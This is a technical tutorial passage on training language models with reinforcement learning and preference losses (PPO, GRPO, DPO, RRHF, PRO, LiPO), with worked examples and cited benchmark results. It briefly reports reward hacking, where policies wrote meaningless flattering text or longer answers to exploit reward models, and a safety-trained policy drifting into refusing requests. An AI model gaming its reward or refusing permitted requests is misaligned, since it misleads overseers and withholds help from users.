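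Suppose the policy gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and the program draws "Paris". Changing one weight slightly moves that probability to 0.9001. The drawn token almost certainly stays the same, so the reward model receives the same text and returns the same score. The derivative of the score with respect to that weight is therefore zero. A larger change might turn the token into "Lyon" and make the score jump, but the derivative is undefined at the jump.

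The expected reward does change smoothly with the weights θ, because it averages the scores of all possible responses, weighted by the policy's probabilities:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$$

Nobody can compute this sum. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. Policy-gradient methods estimate the gradient from a few samples instead. They rely on the rule that the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm:

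$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

The expression on the right is an average over responses drawn from the policy, so a program can estimate it by sampling responses, scoring them and taking the mean. The score only multiplies the gradient of the response's log probability, so no gradient has to pass backward through the reward model. A fact-checking program or a person could therefore supply the score instead.

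SFT also raises the log probability of responses. A policy-gradient update therefore resembles SFT on the model's own responses, except that each response has a weight, and a negative weight lowers the response's probability.

Raw scores make poor weights because their zero point is arbitrary. If the three responses in the earlier ranking example had scores of 11.2, 10.4 and 9.4 instead of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.6, all three weights would be positive, and drawing the worst response would raise its probability. Over a huge number of samples this would even out, since the best response gets the strongest push and the probabilities must sum to 1. In a single batch it is mostly noise. The remedy is to subtract a baseline *b*, such as the average reward for that prompt:

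$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, (r(x,y) - b)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

Subtracting a baseline *b* from the reward doesn't change the expected gradient, as long as *b* doesn't depend on the response. The extra term is *b* times the gradient of the sum of all response probabilities, which is zero because that sum is always 1. The reward minus the baseline estimates the advantage, which is how much better a response is than the policy's average response.

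### Rewarding the policy without letting it drift

If one response scores higher than all the others, a policy that maximizes reward alone gives it a probability of 1 and never writes anything else. Korbak and Perez (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain another problem in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. The reward model learned from responses close to those of the original model, so its scores may be inaccurate for very different text.

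The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy as it was before reinforcement learning:

$$\max_{\pi} \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[ r(x,y) \big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

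The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets how much the reward must increase to offset a given increase in the divergence.

This objective has an exact solution. Define a target distribution that multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

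Taking logarithms and rearranging gives *r* = β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log *Z*. Substituting this for the reward makes the reference probabilities cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} \right] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence in the second is never negative, so the objective is highest when the policy equals π\*. Korbak and Perez read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence that updates it.

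Suppose the three responses from the ranking example, A, B and C, are the only ones possible, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. With β = 1, A's weight is 0.2 × *e*^1.2 = 0.664, B's is 0.5 × *e*^0.4 = 0.746 and C's is 0.3 × *e*^−0.6 = 0.165. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.575, gives the second row below.

| Policy | A (score 1.2) | B (score 0.4) | C (score −0.6) | Expected reward | KL from reference |
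|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Optimum, β = 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 1.16 | 1.39 |
| Always A | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.61 |

At β = 1, B remains the most likely response even though A has a higher reward, because the reference model gave B a much higher probability. A policy that always chose A would get the most reward, but its total after the penalty would be −0.41, compared with 0.26 for the unchanged reference model. At β = 0.2, the penalty is weak enough that A gets nearly all the probability.

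The odds of one response over another change by a factor of *e*^(score difference/β). For A against B, that factor is 2.2 at β = 1 and 55 at β = 0.2. The effect of a given β therefore depends on the scale of the rewards, so β values from different projects aren't directly comparable.

Because the formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities, it gives little probability to a response that the reference model almost never produces. Sampling makes this limit stricter. Liu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning has no reward signal to improve a model that can't produce a single correct answer. This matters more for factuality than for toxicity, since nearly any model can write a polite sentence but may never produce a fact it hasn't learned.

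*Z* is a sum over every possible response, so developers can't compute π\* directly. PPO and GRPO move the policy toward π\* by repeatedly sampling responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the formula for π\* to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

### PPO, step by step

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed PPO at OpenAI and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017).

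1. **Sample.** The policy generates a batch of responses, 512 in InstructGPT's case. The program records the probability that this version of the policy, π_old, gave each token.
2. **Score.** The reward model scores each response.
3. **Charge for drift.** Each token costs β times the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. If a token's probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.2, the cost at InstructGPT's β of 0.02 is 0.02 × 0.69 = 0.014. If its probability has fallen, the cost is negative.
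4. **Predict.** A value network reads the prompt and the tokens written so far, and predicts the total reward still to come.
5. **Compute advantages.** The program compares the rewards that followed each token with the value network's predictions.
6. **Update.** The policy's weights change to favor tokens with positive advantages, within the limit described below. The value network trains to reduce the squared error of its predictions.
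7. **Repeat.** The updated policy generates a new batch.

Summed over a whole response, the penalties in step 3 equal β times the log of the response's probability ratio. Subtracting this sum from the score gives the quantity inside the KL-penalized objective.

The limit in step 6 exists because sampling is expensive and developers want several updates from each batch. After the first update, however, the responses come from a slightly outdated policy. Schulman and colleagues report that repeated steps on the plain policy-gradient loss often change the policy so much that they ruin it. PPO instead uses the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the program sampled it, and clips that ratio:

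$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad L_t = \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

Here *A*ₜ is the token's advantage, and training maximizes the average of *L*ₜ. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when sampled, and ε is 0.2. If its advantage is positive, raising its probability increases *L*ₜ until the probability reaches 0.12, after which the token contributes no gradient. If its advantage is negative, the gradient stops once the probability falls to 0.08. Because the formula takes a minimum, clipping doesn't apply when the probability has moved the wrong way. For example, if the token has a positive advantage but its probability has dropped to 0.05, its gradient can still raise it.

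A test on seven simulated robot tasks compared ways to limit each policy update, with scores scaled so that 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. Training without a limit averaged −0.39, clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty averaged 0.74. Those policies were tiny networks that moved robot joints, so the results are weak evidence about language models, although InstructGPT used the same ε.

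Training with clipping still needs the penalty on drift from the reference model, because clipping only limits how far the policy moves from the version that generated the current batch. That limit resets with every batch, so the policy could still end up far from its starting point after hundreds of steps.

InstructGPT's training used 256,000 responses to about 31,000 prompts over 500 rounds. Each round split its 512 responses into eight groups of 64 and used each group once. The policy hadn't yet changed for the first group, so every ratio was 1 and clipping had no effect.

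### InstructGPT's pretraining term

Plain PPO made InstructGPT worse at some public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. To counter this, Ouyang and colleagues added a term that rewards the policy for predicting ordinary text:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[ \log \pi_\theta(z) \big]$$

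The passages *z* come from GPT-3's pretraining data. The loss is the negative of the whole expression. For each group of responses, the program computed the PPO gradient and the pretraining gradient in turn and added them, with γ set to 27.8. Training used eight times as many pretraining passages as responses.

The KL penalty alone can't keep the policy from losing skills, because it measures drift only on responses that the policy writes to the training prompts. If few of those prompts ask for a translation, the policy can lose the ability to translate with little increase in the penalty. The pretraining term covers a much wider range of text, though it measures next-token prediction rather than the quality of answers.

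### GRPO replaces the value network with a group average

PPO's value network takes a lot of memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, notes that the network is typically about as large as the policy. It may also be hard to train, because the reward model usually gives a score only at the last token, while the value network must make a prediction at every token.

GRPO needs no value network because its baseline is the average reward of several responses that the policy generates for the same prompt. For responses A, B and C from the example, the average is 0.33 and the advantages are 0.87, 0.07 and −0.93. Training raises A's probability, lowers C's and barely changes B's.

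Subtracting the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt suits a reward model trained on rankings, because its scores aren't comparable between prompts. The subtraction removes any constant that raises or lowers all the scores for one prompt. With PPO, the value network would have to learn that constant for each prompt.

GRPO uses less memory than PPO, but according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often run it with far more responses per prompt. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per prompt and scored them with a learned reward model. Its policy's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

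The original GRPO objective for one prompt, with *G* responses of lengths |*y*ᵢ|, is

$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \Big[ \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, k_{i,t} \Big], \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

The clipping is the same as in PPO, but the KL cost *k* now sits in the loss instead of the reward, which keeps it out of the advantages. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it for each token from *u*, the reference model's probability divided by the policy's:

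$$k = u - \log u - 1$$

This estimate is never negative. A token whose probability has doubled since training began has *u* = 0.5 and a penalty of 0.19, and a token whose probability has halved has *u* = 2 and a penalty of 0.31. The average of the estimate over tokens drawn from the policy equals the KL divergence.

### Whether to divide by the standard deviation

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and it divides the sum over each response's tokens by the response's length. The basic policy gradient doesn't require either division. Liu and colleagues argue that both bias training, and they call the version without them Dr. GRPO.

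In the example the standard deviation is 0.74, so dividing by it turns the advantages 0.87, 0.07 and −0.93 into 1.18, 0.09 and −1.27. This hardly matters for one group, but it puts all groups on the same scale. Three responses with scores of 0.41, 0.40 and 0.39 would get advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22, about as large as those in a group with one excellent response and one terrible one. With a toxicity reward, tiny differences in the classifier's score could therefore produce a full-sized update even when every response to a prompt is harmless.

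With rewards of 0 or 1, the division gives extra weight to prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always answers correctly. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, apart from clipping, GRPO with large groups maximizes 2 arcsin √*p* instead of *p*, where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. The slope of that function is 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), so a prompt with a 1% success rate counts about five times as much as one with a 50% rate.

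Dividing by length penalizes each token of a long bad response less than each token of a short one. If response C is 100 tokens long, its advantage of −0.93 puts a weight of −0.0093 on each token. If it is 400 tokens long, the weight is only −0.0023. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes incorrect answers grow longer during training. They found the same division in several open-source PPO programs, although it isn't part of PPO's formula.

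Experiments have given different results on how much this matters. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained models on the number puzzle Countdown. With division by the standard deviation, responses grew much longer and the training reward stalled. The problem recurred when only the negative advantages were kept and disappeared when only the positive ones were. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found very little difference when training a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics for only 80 steps. Standard GRPO reached an accuracy of 0.526, and two runs of Dr. GRPO reached 0.529 and 0.544, a gain no larger than the variation between runs. All of these experiments used problems with checkable answers, so they don't show which version works better with a toxicity or factuality reward.

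In either version, the model learns nothing from a group in which every response gets the same reward, because all the advantages are zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) handles this by collecting responses with nonzero advantages until there are enough for a full batch. Exact ties are unlikely with a learned reward model, which returns a decimal number, but common with a reward that only marks a response as correct or incorrect.

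### Spreading one score over many tokens

A reward model gives one score to a response that may contain hundreds of tokens, and the update has to change the probability of each token separately. Reinforcement learning researchers use the term "credit assignment" for the problem of dividing the score among the tokens.

PPO divides it using changes in the value network's predictions. Write *V*ₜ for the prediction just before token *t* and *r*ₜ for the reward at that token, which includes any KL cost. With no discount for later rewards, as in InstructGPT, the advantage is

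$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\, \delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

where λ is a setting between 0 and 1, and the prediction after the last token is 0. Suppose response C is "Hello you idiot", with one token per word and a score of −0.6. In the first round the policy still equals the reference model, so the KL cost is zero.

| Token | Prediction before it | PPO advantage, λ = 0 | PPO advantage, λ = 1 | GRPO advantage, no division |
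|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.93 |
| you | 0.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | −0.93 |
| idiot | 0.4 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.93 |

With λ = 0, "idiot" gets nearly all the blame, but only because the predictions invented for this example are sensible. With a badly trained value network, the wrong word would get the blame. With λ = 1, each advantage is the final score minus the prediction at that point. This depends less on the value network, but it also lowers the probability of "Hello". Developers usually choose a λ between 0 and 1.

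GRPO gives all three tokens the same advantage. It can still learn which word lowered the reward, because "Hello" also appears in good responses, where its advantage is positive, and "idiot" rarely does. This takes many samples. Tokens the policy didn't write should get no credit, so *CriticSearch* (2025), which trains a model to search the web, excludes the retrieved text from the update.

Another solution is to give rewards more often. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) scored toxicity after every sentence with Perspective API. Each sentence's reward was the toxicity of the text before it minus the toxicity of the text including it. If the score is 0.05 after the first sentence, 0.60 after the second and 0.55 after the third, the rewards are −0.05, −0.55 and +0.05, counting empty text as 0. They add up to −0.55, the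 negative of the final score. The ordinary reward for the whole response was 1 minus the final score, which differs only by a constant, so both methods favor the same complete responses. The sentence rewards, however, penalize the specific sentences that raise the toxicity score.

Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 both ways with PPO. They drew four continuations of each test prompt and averaged the highest toxicity scores.

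| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward per response | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| One reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Giving each sentence its own reward lowered toxicity further and left the text almost as predictable as before. Toxicity also fell in fewer training steps, though each response required more calls to the toxicity classifier, Perspective. Responses had at most 48 tokens, so the method had little text to divide. Perspective also supplied both the reward and the final toxicity score.

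In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (2025), Zhou, Ji and colleagues rewarded individual tokens. They trained a reward model to rewrite rejected responses as preferred ones. Tokens before the first mismatch between the policy's response and the rewrite earned +1. From that mismatch on, a token earned −1 if the reward model would have written a different one and 0 otherwise. They then trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policies to be safer. GPT-4 compared the policies' safety with the starting model's, and a separate reward model scored helpfulness.

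| Reward used in PPO | Safety win rate | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.50 | −2.65 |
| Ordinary reward model, one score | 0.60 | −12.23 |
| Rewriting model, token rewards added into one score | 0.64 | −8.22 |
| Rewriting model, separate token rewards | 0.81 | −4.03 |

The policy trained with the ordinary reward model ended up refusing requests, which explains its low helpfulness score. The bottom two rows are the fairest test of credit assignment because they use the same reward model. In that comparison, keeping the token rewards separate improved both safety and helpfulness. The win rates varied considerably (the reported spreads were 0.15 to 0.24 for the trained policies), but the 2-billion-parameter policies showed the same pattern.

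### Algorithms in recent recipes

Recipes published in 2025 and 2026 mostly use GRPO or a close variant. DeepSeek had already applied GRPO beyond mathematics in 2024, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* credits it with bringing a general-purpose model closer to human preferences. *DeepDiver* (2025) uses it to train a model that searches the web, and *SmartSnap* (2025) to train agents that collect evidence of their own work. PPO is still in use, including in the 2025 RewardBench 2 experiments.

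Two methods that train directly for factuality both use GRPO, but with different rewards. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the response and retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) combines the share of supported claims with rewards for detail and relevance.

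| Recipe | Baseline | Divides by standard deviation | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Value network | No group to divide | In the reward, β = 0.02 |
| *DeepSeekMath* | Group average | Yes | In the loss, β = 0.04 |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | Group average | Yes | In the loss, β = 0.001 or 0.003 |
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | Group average | No | In the loss |

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also make only one update per batch. They compute the gradient before the policy has changed, so every probability ratio is 1, clipping has no effect, and the method reduces to the basic policy gradient with a group average as its baseline.

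With a 0-or-1 reward, all responses that pass the check score the same, so under the optimum formula they keep their relative probabilities from the reference model. With β as low as 0.001, responses that fail the check lose almost all their probability at the optimum. The optimal policy is then the reference model with its detectably false responses removed, although a limited amount of training won't fully reach it.

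Both recipes keep the KL penalty, while many developers training models on mathematics drop it. Liu and colleagues justify dropping it when an exact rule checks the answer, because the rule stays accurate however much the policy changes. But a fact-checker that relies on web documents and another language model can make mistakes, so the policy can still exploit errors in a factuality reward.

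## Training on rankings without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces both the reward model and the repeated sampling of responses with a single loss function on preference pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived the loss in *Direct Preference Optimization* by rearranging the formula for the best policy under a given reward, so that it gives the reward under which a given policy would be the best.

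### From the optimal policy to a loss

Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Developers can't compute *Z*, but the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log *Z*(*x*), so it cancels:

$$P(w \succ l) = \sigma(r_w - r_l) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l \mid x)}\right)$$

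DPO puts the policy being trained in place of the unknown optimum and minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the pairwise loss for a reward model, with each score replaced by β times a log-ratio. The log-ratio measures how much training has changed a response's log probability relative to the reference model.

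Suppose β is 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used. The preferred response has a log-ratio of +0.5, so it is 65% more likely than before training. The rejected response has a log-ratio of −1.0, so it is 63% less likely. The difference is 1.5, and multiplying it by β gives a margin of 0.15. The predicted probability that people prefer the first response is then σ(0.15) = 0.537, and the loss is 0.62. Before training, both log-ratios were 0, so the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69.

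A small β lets the policy move far from the reference model. With β = 0.1, the policy must raise the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, to predict the preference with a probability of 0.9. If both responses are 200 tokens long, the policy can do this by shifting each token's log probability by an average of only 0.055, upward in the preferred response and downward in the rejected one.

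The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(l \mid x)\big]$$

where *m* is the margin. Each update pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down, and the factor σ(−*m*) gives more weight to pairs that the policy orders wrongly. It is 0.463 in the example and would be 0.537 if the log-ratios were the other way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

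The weight also shrinks as the margin grows, so training updates gradually weaken. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) counteract this in *LSC-DPO* by lowering β whenever the average margin gets too large. They compared 11 preference losses on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares responses with a baseline's and the win rate is adjusted for length. On Llama3-8B, their method scored 22.7% and plain DPO 19.2%. Only three of the other nine losses beat plain DPO, by at most half a percentage point.

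### The policy as its own reward model

A policy trained with DPO assigns every response an implicit reward, equal to β times its log-ratio. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C had scores of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.6. At β = 1, the optimal policy's log-ratios are 0.75, −0.05 and −1.05. Each is 0.45 below the response's score, so the differences between responses are unchanged.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that for any reward function, exactly one policy has implicit rewards that match it up to a constant for each prompt, as long as the reference model gives every response some probability. These constants change neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy, so DPO can represent any preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward model can.

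Developers can therefore use the policy as an implicit reward model, scoring a new response by comparing its probability under the policy and the reference model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that these scores are less reliable on unfamiliar text than those from a separate reward model. The two kinds of reward model can share the same data, loss and starting network, and differ only in how they compute the score. Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to the implicit model relying more on superficial cues in individual tokens. This may impair its judgment of factuality more than of toxicity, since a single word often makes a response insulting, while a wrong date looks much like a right one.

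### Learning from the whole ranking

DPO in its usual form takes two responses at a time. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, use a whole ranking and do without a reference model. They score each response by its average log probability per token, *p*, and add two losses:

$$L_{\text{RRHF}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j) \;-\; \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{best},t} \mid x, y_{\text{best},<t})$$

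The first sum penalizes every pair in which the worse response has the higher average. If the ranking is A, B, C and the averages are −1.2, −1.0 and −1.5, only A and B are out of order, and they contribute 0.2. The penalty is zero once A's average exceeds B's by any amount. The second sum is the ordinary SFT loss on the top-ranked response.

RRHF needs one or two networks during training, while PPO needs four. When people compared the two methods on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, RRHF won 27% of the comparisons, lost 25% and tied the rest. RRHF didn't use a reward model in the training loop, but these experiments still relied on one to rank the training responses beforehand.

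Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, put the same per-token averages into the Plackett-Luce formula. Their method, PRO, also includes an SFT term. They trained LLaMA-7B on Anthropic's data and scored the results with a reward model they hadn't used in training.

| Responses ranked for each prompt | DPO | PRO |
|---|---|---|
| The original two | 52.75 | 55.35 |
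| The original two and one from Alpaca | 59.27 | 58.72 |
| The original two and one from ChatGPT | 64.10 | 67.97 |

The source of the third response mattered more than the choice of loss. With the original pairs, PRO's largest advantage over DPO was on harmlessness, where it scored 62.96 to DPO's 54.43. It scored slightly lower than DPO on the basic helpfulness set. Song, Yu and colleagues suggest that harmlessness is easier to learn because it mostly involves style and politeness, while helpfulness requires knowledge that the model may lack. They didn't test this explanation, but it seems plausible because supplying a fact takes knowledge that removing an insult doesn't.

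DPO also has a Plackett-Luce version, which Rafailov and colleagues derived but didn't test. It is the earlier Plackett-Luce loss with implicit rewards in place of the reward model's scores, and *Z* cancels here too because it multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction equally. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, compared this loss with pairwise DPO on rankings of eight responses, giving the pairwise version every pair in the ranking. They also tested a loss of their own, LiPO-λ, which weights each pair by

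$$\Delta_{ij} = \left| 2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j} \right| \cdot \left| \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)} \right|$$

where ψ is a quality label between 0 and 1 and τ is the response's current position when the policy's own scores set the order. A plain ranking treats labels of 0.99 and 0.50 in the same way as labels of 0.51 and 0.50. For two responses in the same positions, LiPO-λ gives the first pair about 58 times as much weight. The second factor puts more weight on mistakes near the top of the list.

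| Loss | Summaries: win rate (%) | Dialogue: win rate (%) | Summaries: people's first choice (%) | Dialogue: people's first choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise DPO | 67.1 | 44.8 | 19 | 20 |
| Plackett-Luce DPO | 67.1 | 43.3 | 16 | 20 |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3 | 47.9 | 40 | 27 |

To measure the win rates, a language model compared responses from 770-million-parameter policies with the datasets' own responses. The last two columns show how often people picked each policy's response as the best of the three, and the rest were ties. Plackett-Luce did no better than splitting the ranking into pairs. Most of the loss functions produced better policies when lists had more than two responses, but only LiPO-λ gained consistently from longer lists. A developer with full rankings should therefore use the whole ranking, but has little reason to prefer Plackett-Luce over pairs.

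### When the preferred response becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −0.5 and −2.0 would give the same loss as the +0.5 and −1.0 in the worked example, but the preferred response would be 39% less likely than before training. Since both responses would become less likely and probabilities sum to 1, the total probability of all other responses must rise.

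*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls it "likelihood displacement" when the preferred response becomes less likely even as the loss keeps improving. This is harmless if the responses that become more likely are just as good, such as paraphrases of the preferred one. But it can be catastrophic, even when training on a single prompt with one-token responses. If a model is trained to prefer a polite reply to an insult, the loss can fall while both become less likely, and the loss doesn't control which responses replace them.

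Displacement also occurs on test data, where *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log probability of both preferred and rejected responses fell. The paper identifies similarity between the two responses as an important cause. Further training usually doesn't reverse the decline. In an experiment in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the preferred responses that became less likely during the first pass through the data kept becoming less likely in each of the next three passes.

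Part of the cause is how DPO fits win rates. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that an update raises a response's probability when the response wins more of its comparisons than the policy's implicit rewards predict. A response that wins 60% of the time would lose probability if the policy already predicted 70%. The SFT terms in RRHF and PRO counteract this by directly raising the top response's probability.

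### Fixed data compared with fresh samples

DPO needs only the policy and the reference model during training, and it avoids generating responses, which is slow. But its data come from an earlier model. As the policy changes, it may start to write responses with faults that appear in no training pair, and the loss can't penalize them. Researchers call training on a fixed dataset offline training, and training on new responses from the current policy online training.

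In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues found that offline DPO did at least as well as PPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Their models had at most 6 billion parameters. They had no strong PPO baseline for dialogue, because they couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to beat Pythia-2.8B, the pretrained model they had used to build their DPO policy.

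The DPO loss also works online. The policy writes several responses, a reward model or an automatic checker scores them, and the best and worst form a new pair. This brings back the sampling loop and the separate scorer, but it lets researchers test the effect of fresh data without changing the loss. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) did this with a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries. Five rounds of fresh pairs brought large gains, while five passes over the first round's pairs stopped helping early and made the model worse after the first pass.

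Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison that included GRPO in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. In every run, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct either on mathematics problems, with an answer checker, or on ordinary user requests, with a reward model. GPT-4o judged the responses to the user requests.

| Training | Math500 accuracy (%) | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | Arena-Hard score |
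|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new samples every 10 updates | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Moving from offline to online DPO added 5 to 23 points, while online DPO and GRPO differed by at most 4 points, and which of the two scored higher depended on the test. Using fresh data therefore mattered much more than choosing between these two losses. Refreshing the samples every 10 updates achieved most of the gain and lets developers generate responses in parallel. Refreshing them every 100 updates worked just as well in the mathematics runs but made training on user requests too unstable. Displacement was mild in the online mathematics runs, and adding an SFT term didn't help.

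Lanchantin and colleagues used only one starting model and measured neither toxicity nor factuality. Responses to user requests also grew longer during online training, because the policy exploited the reward model's tendency to score longer responses higher. They chose model versions by length-adjusted reward to limit this effect.

Other recent comparisons are less clear-cut:

- *Aletheia* (2026) trained models to judge computer code and tested how well they picked the best of several solutions. GRPO beat offline DPO by 23.27 points at 1.5 billion parameters but by only 6.65 at 14 billion, and DPO was cheaper.
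- *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) found DPO, GRPO and PPO within 0.25 points of one another on each of three models. On the two with a reported score before training, none of these methods moved the average by more than 0.15 points, so the tie is weak evidence that they are equally good.
- *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to write plans, and DPO had a slightly higher success rate than GRPO, at 0.21 against 0.18.

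Fresh samples also give the policy more chances to exploit a faulty scorer. When Yuan and colleagues ran RRHF online, the average reward rose from about −1.0 to 0.34, but the responses' perplexity rose from about 15 to 64. The policy had learned to write friendly but meaningless text that thanked the user and offered more help. Adding a KL penalty brought the perplexity down to 19.8 and the reward to −0.86, still better than offline training. The penalty also required a reference model and another setting to tune, which RRHF was designed to avoid.

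## Combining a toxicity reward with a factuality reward

PPO and GRPO maximize a single number, so a developer with separate toxicity and factuality scores needs a rule for combining them. Training one reward model on overall rankings avoids this step, but leaves the rankers to weigh toxicity against factual errors, and they may each do so differently.

People also find overall rankings harder to agree on. In *Safe RLHF*, by Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), crowdworkers agreed on 69% of comparisons when they judged helpfulness separately and 67% when they judged harmlessness separately, but on only 62% when they gave a single overall preference. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap in reward models for long answers. Their model of overall preferences predicted 57.2% of people's choices, not far above the 50% expected by chance, while a model of completeness alone predicted 70.9%.

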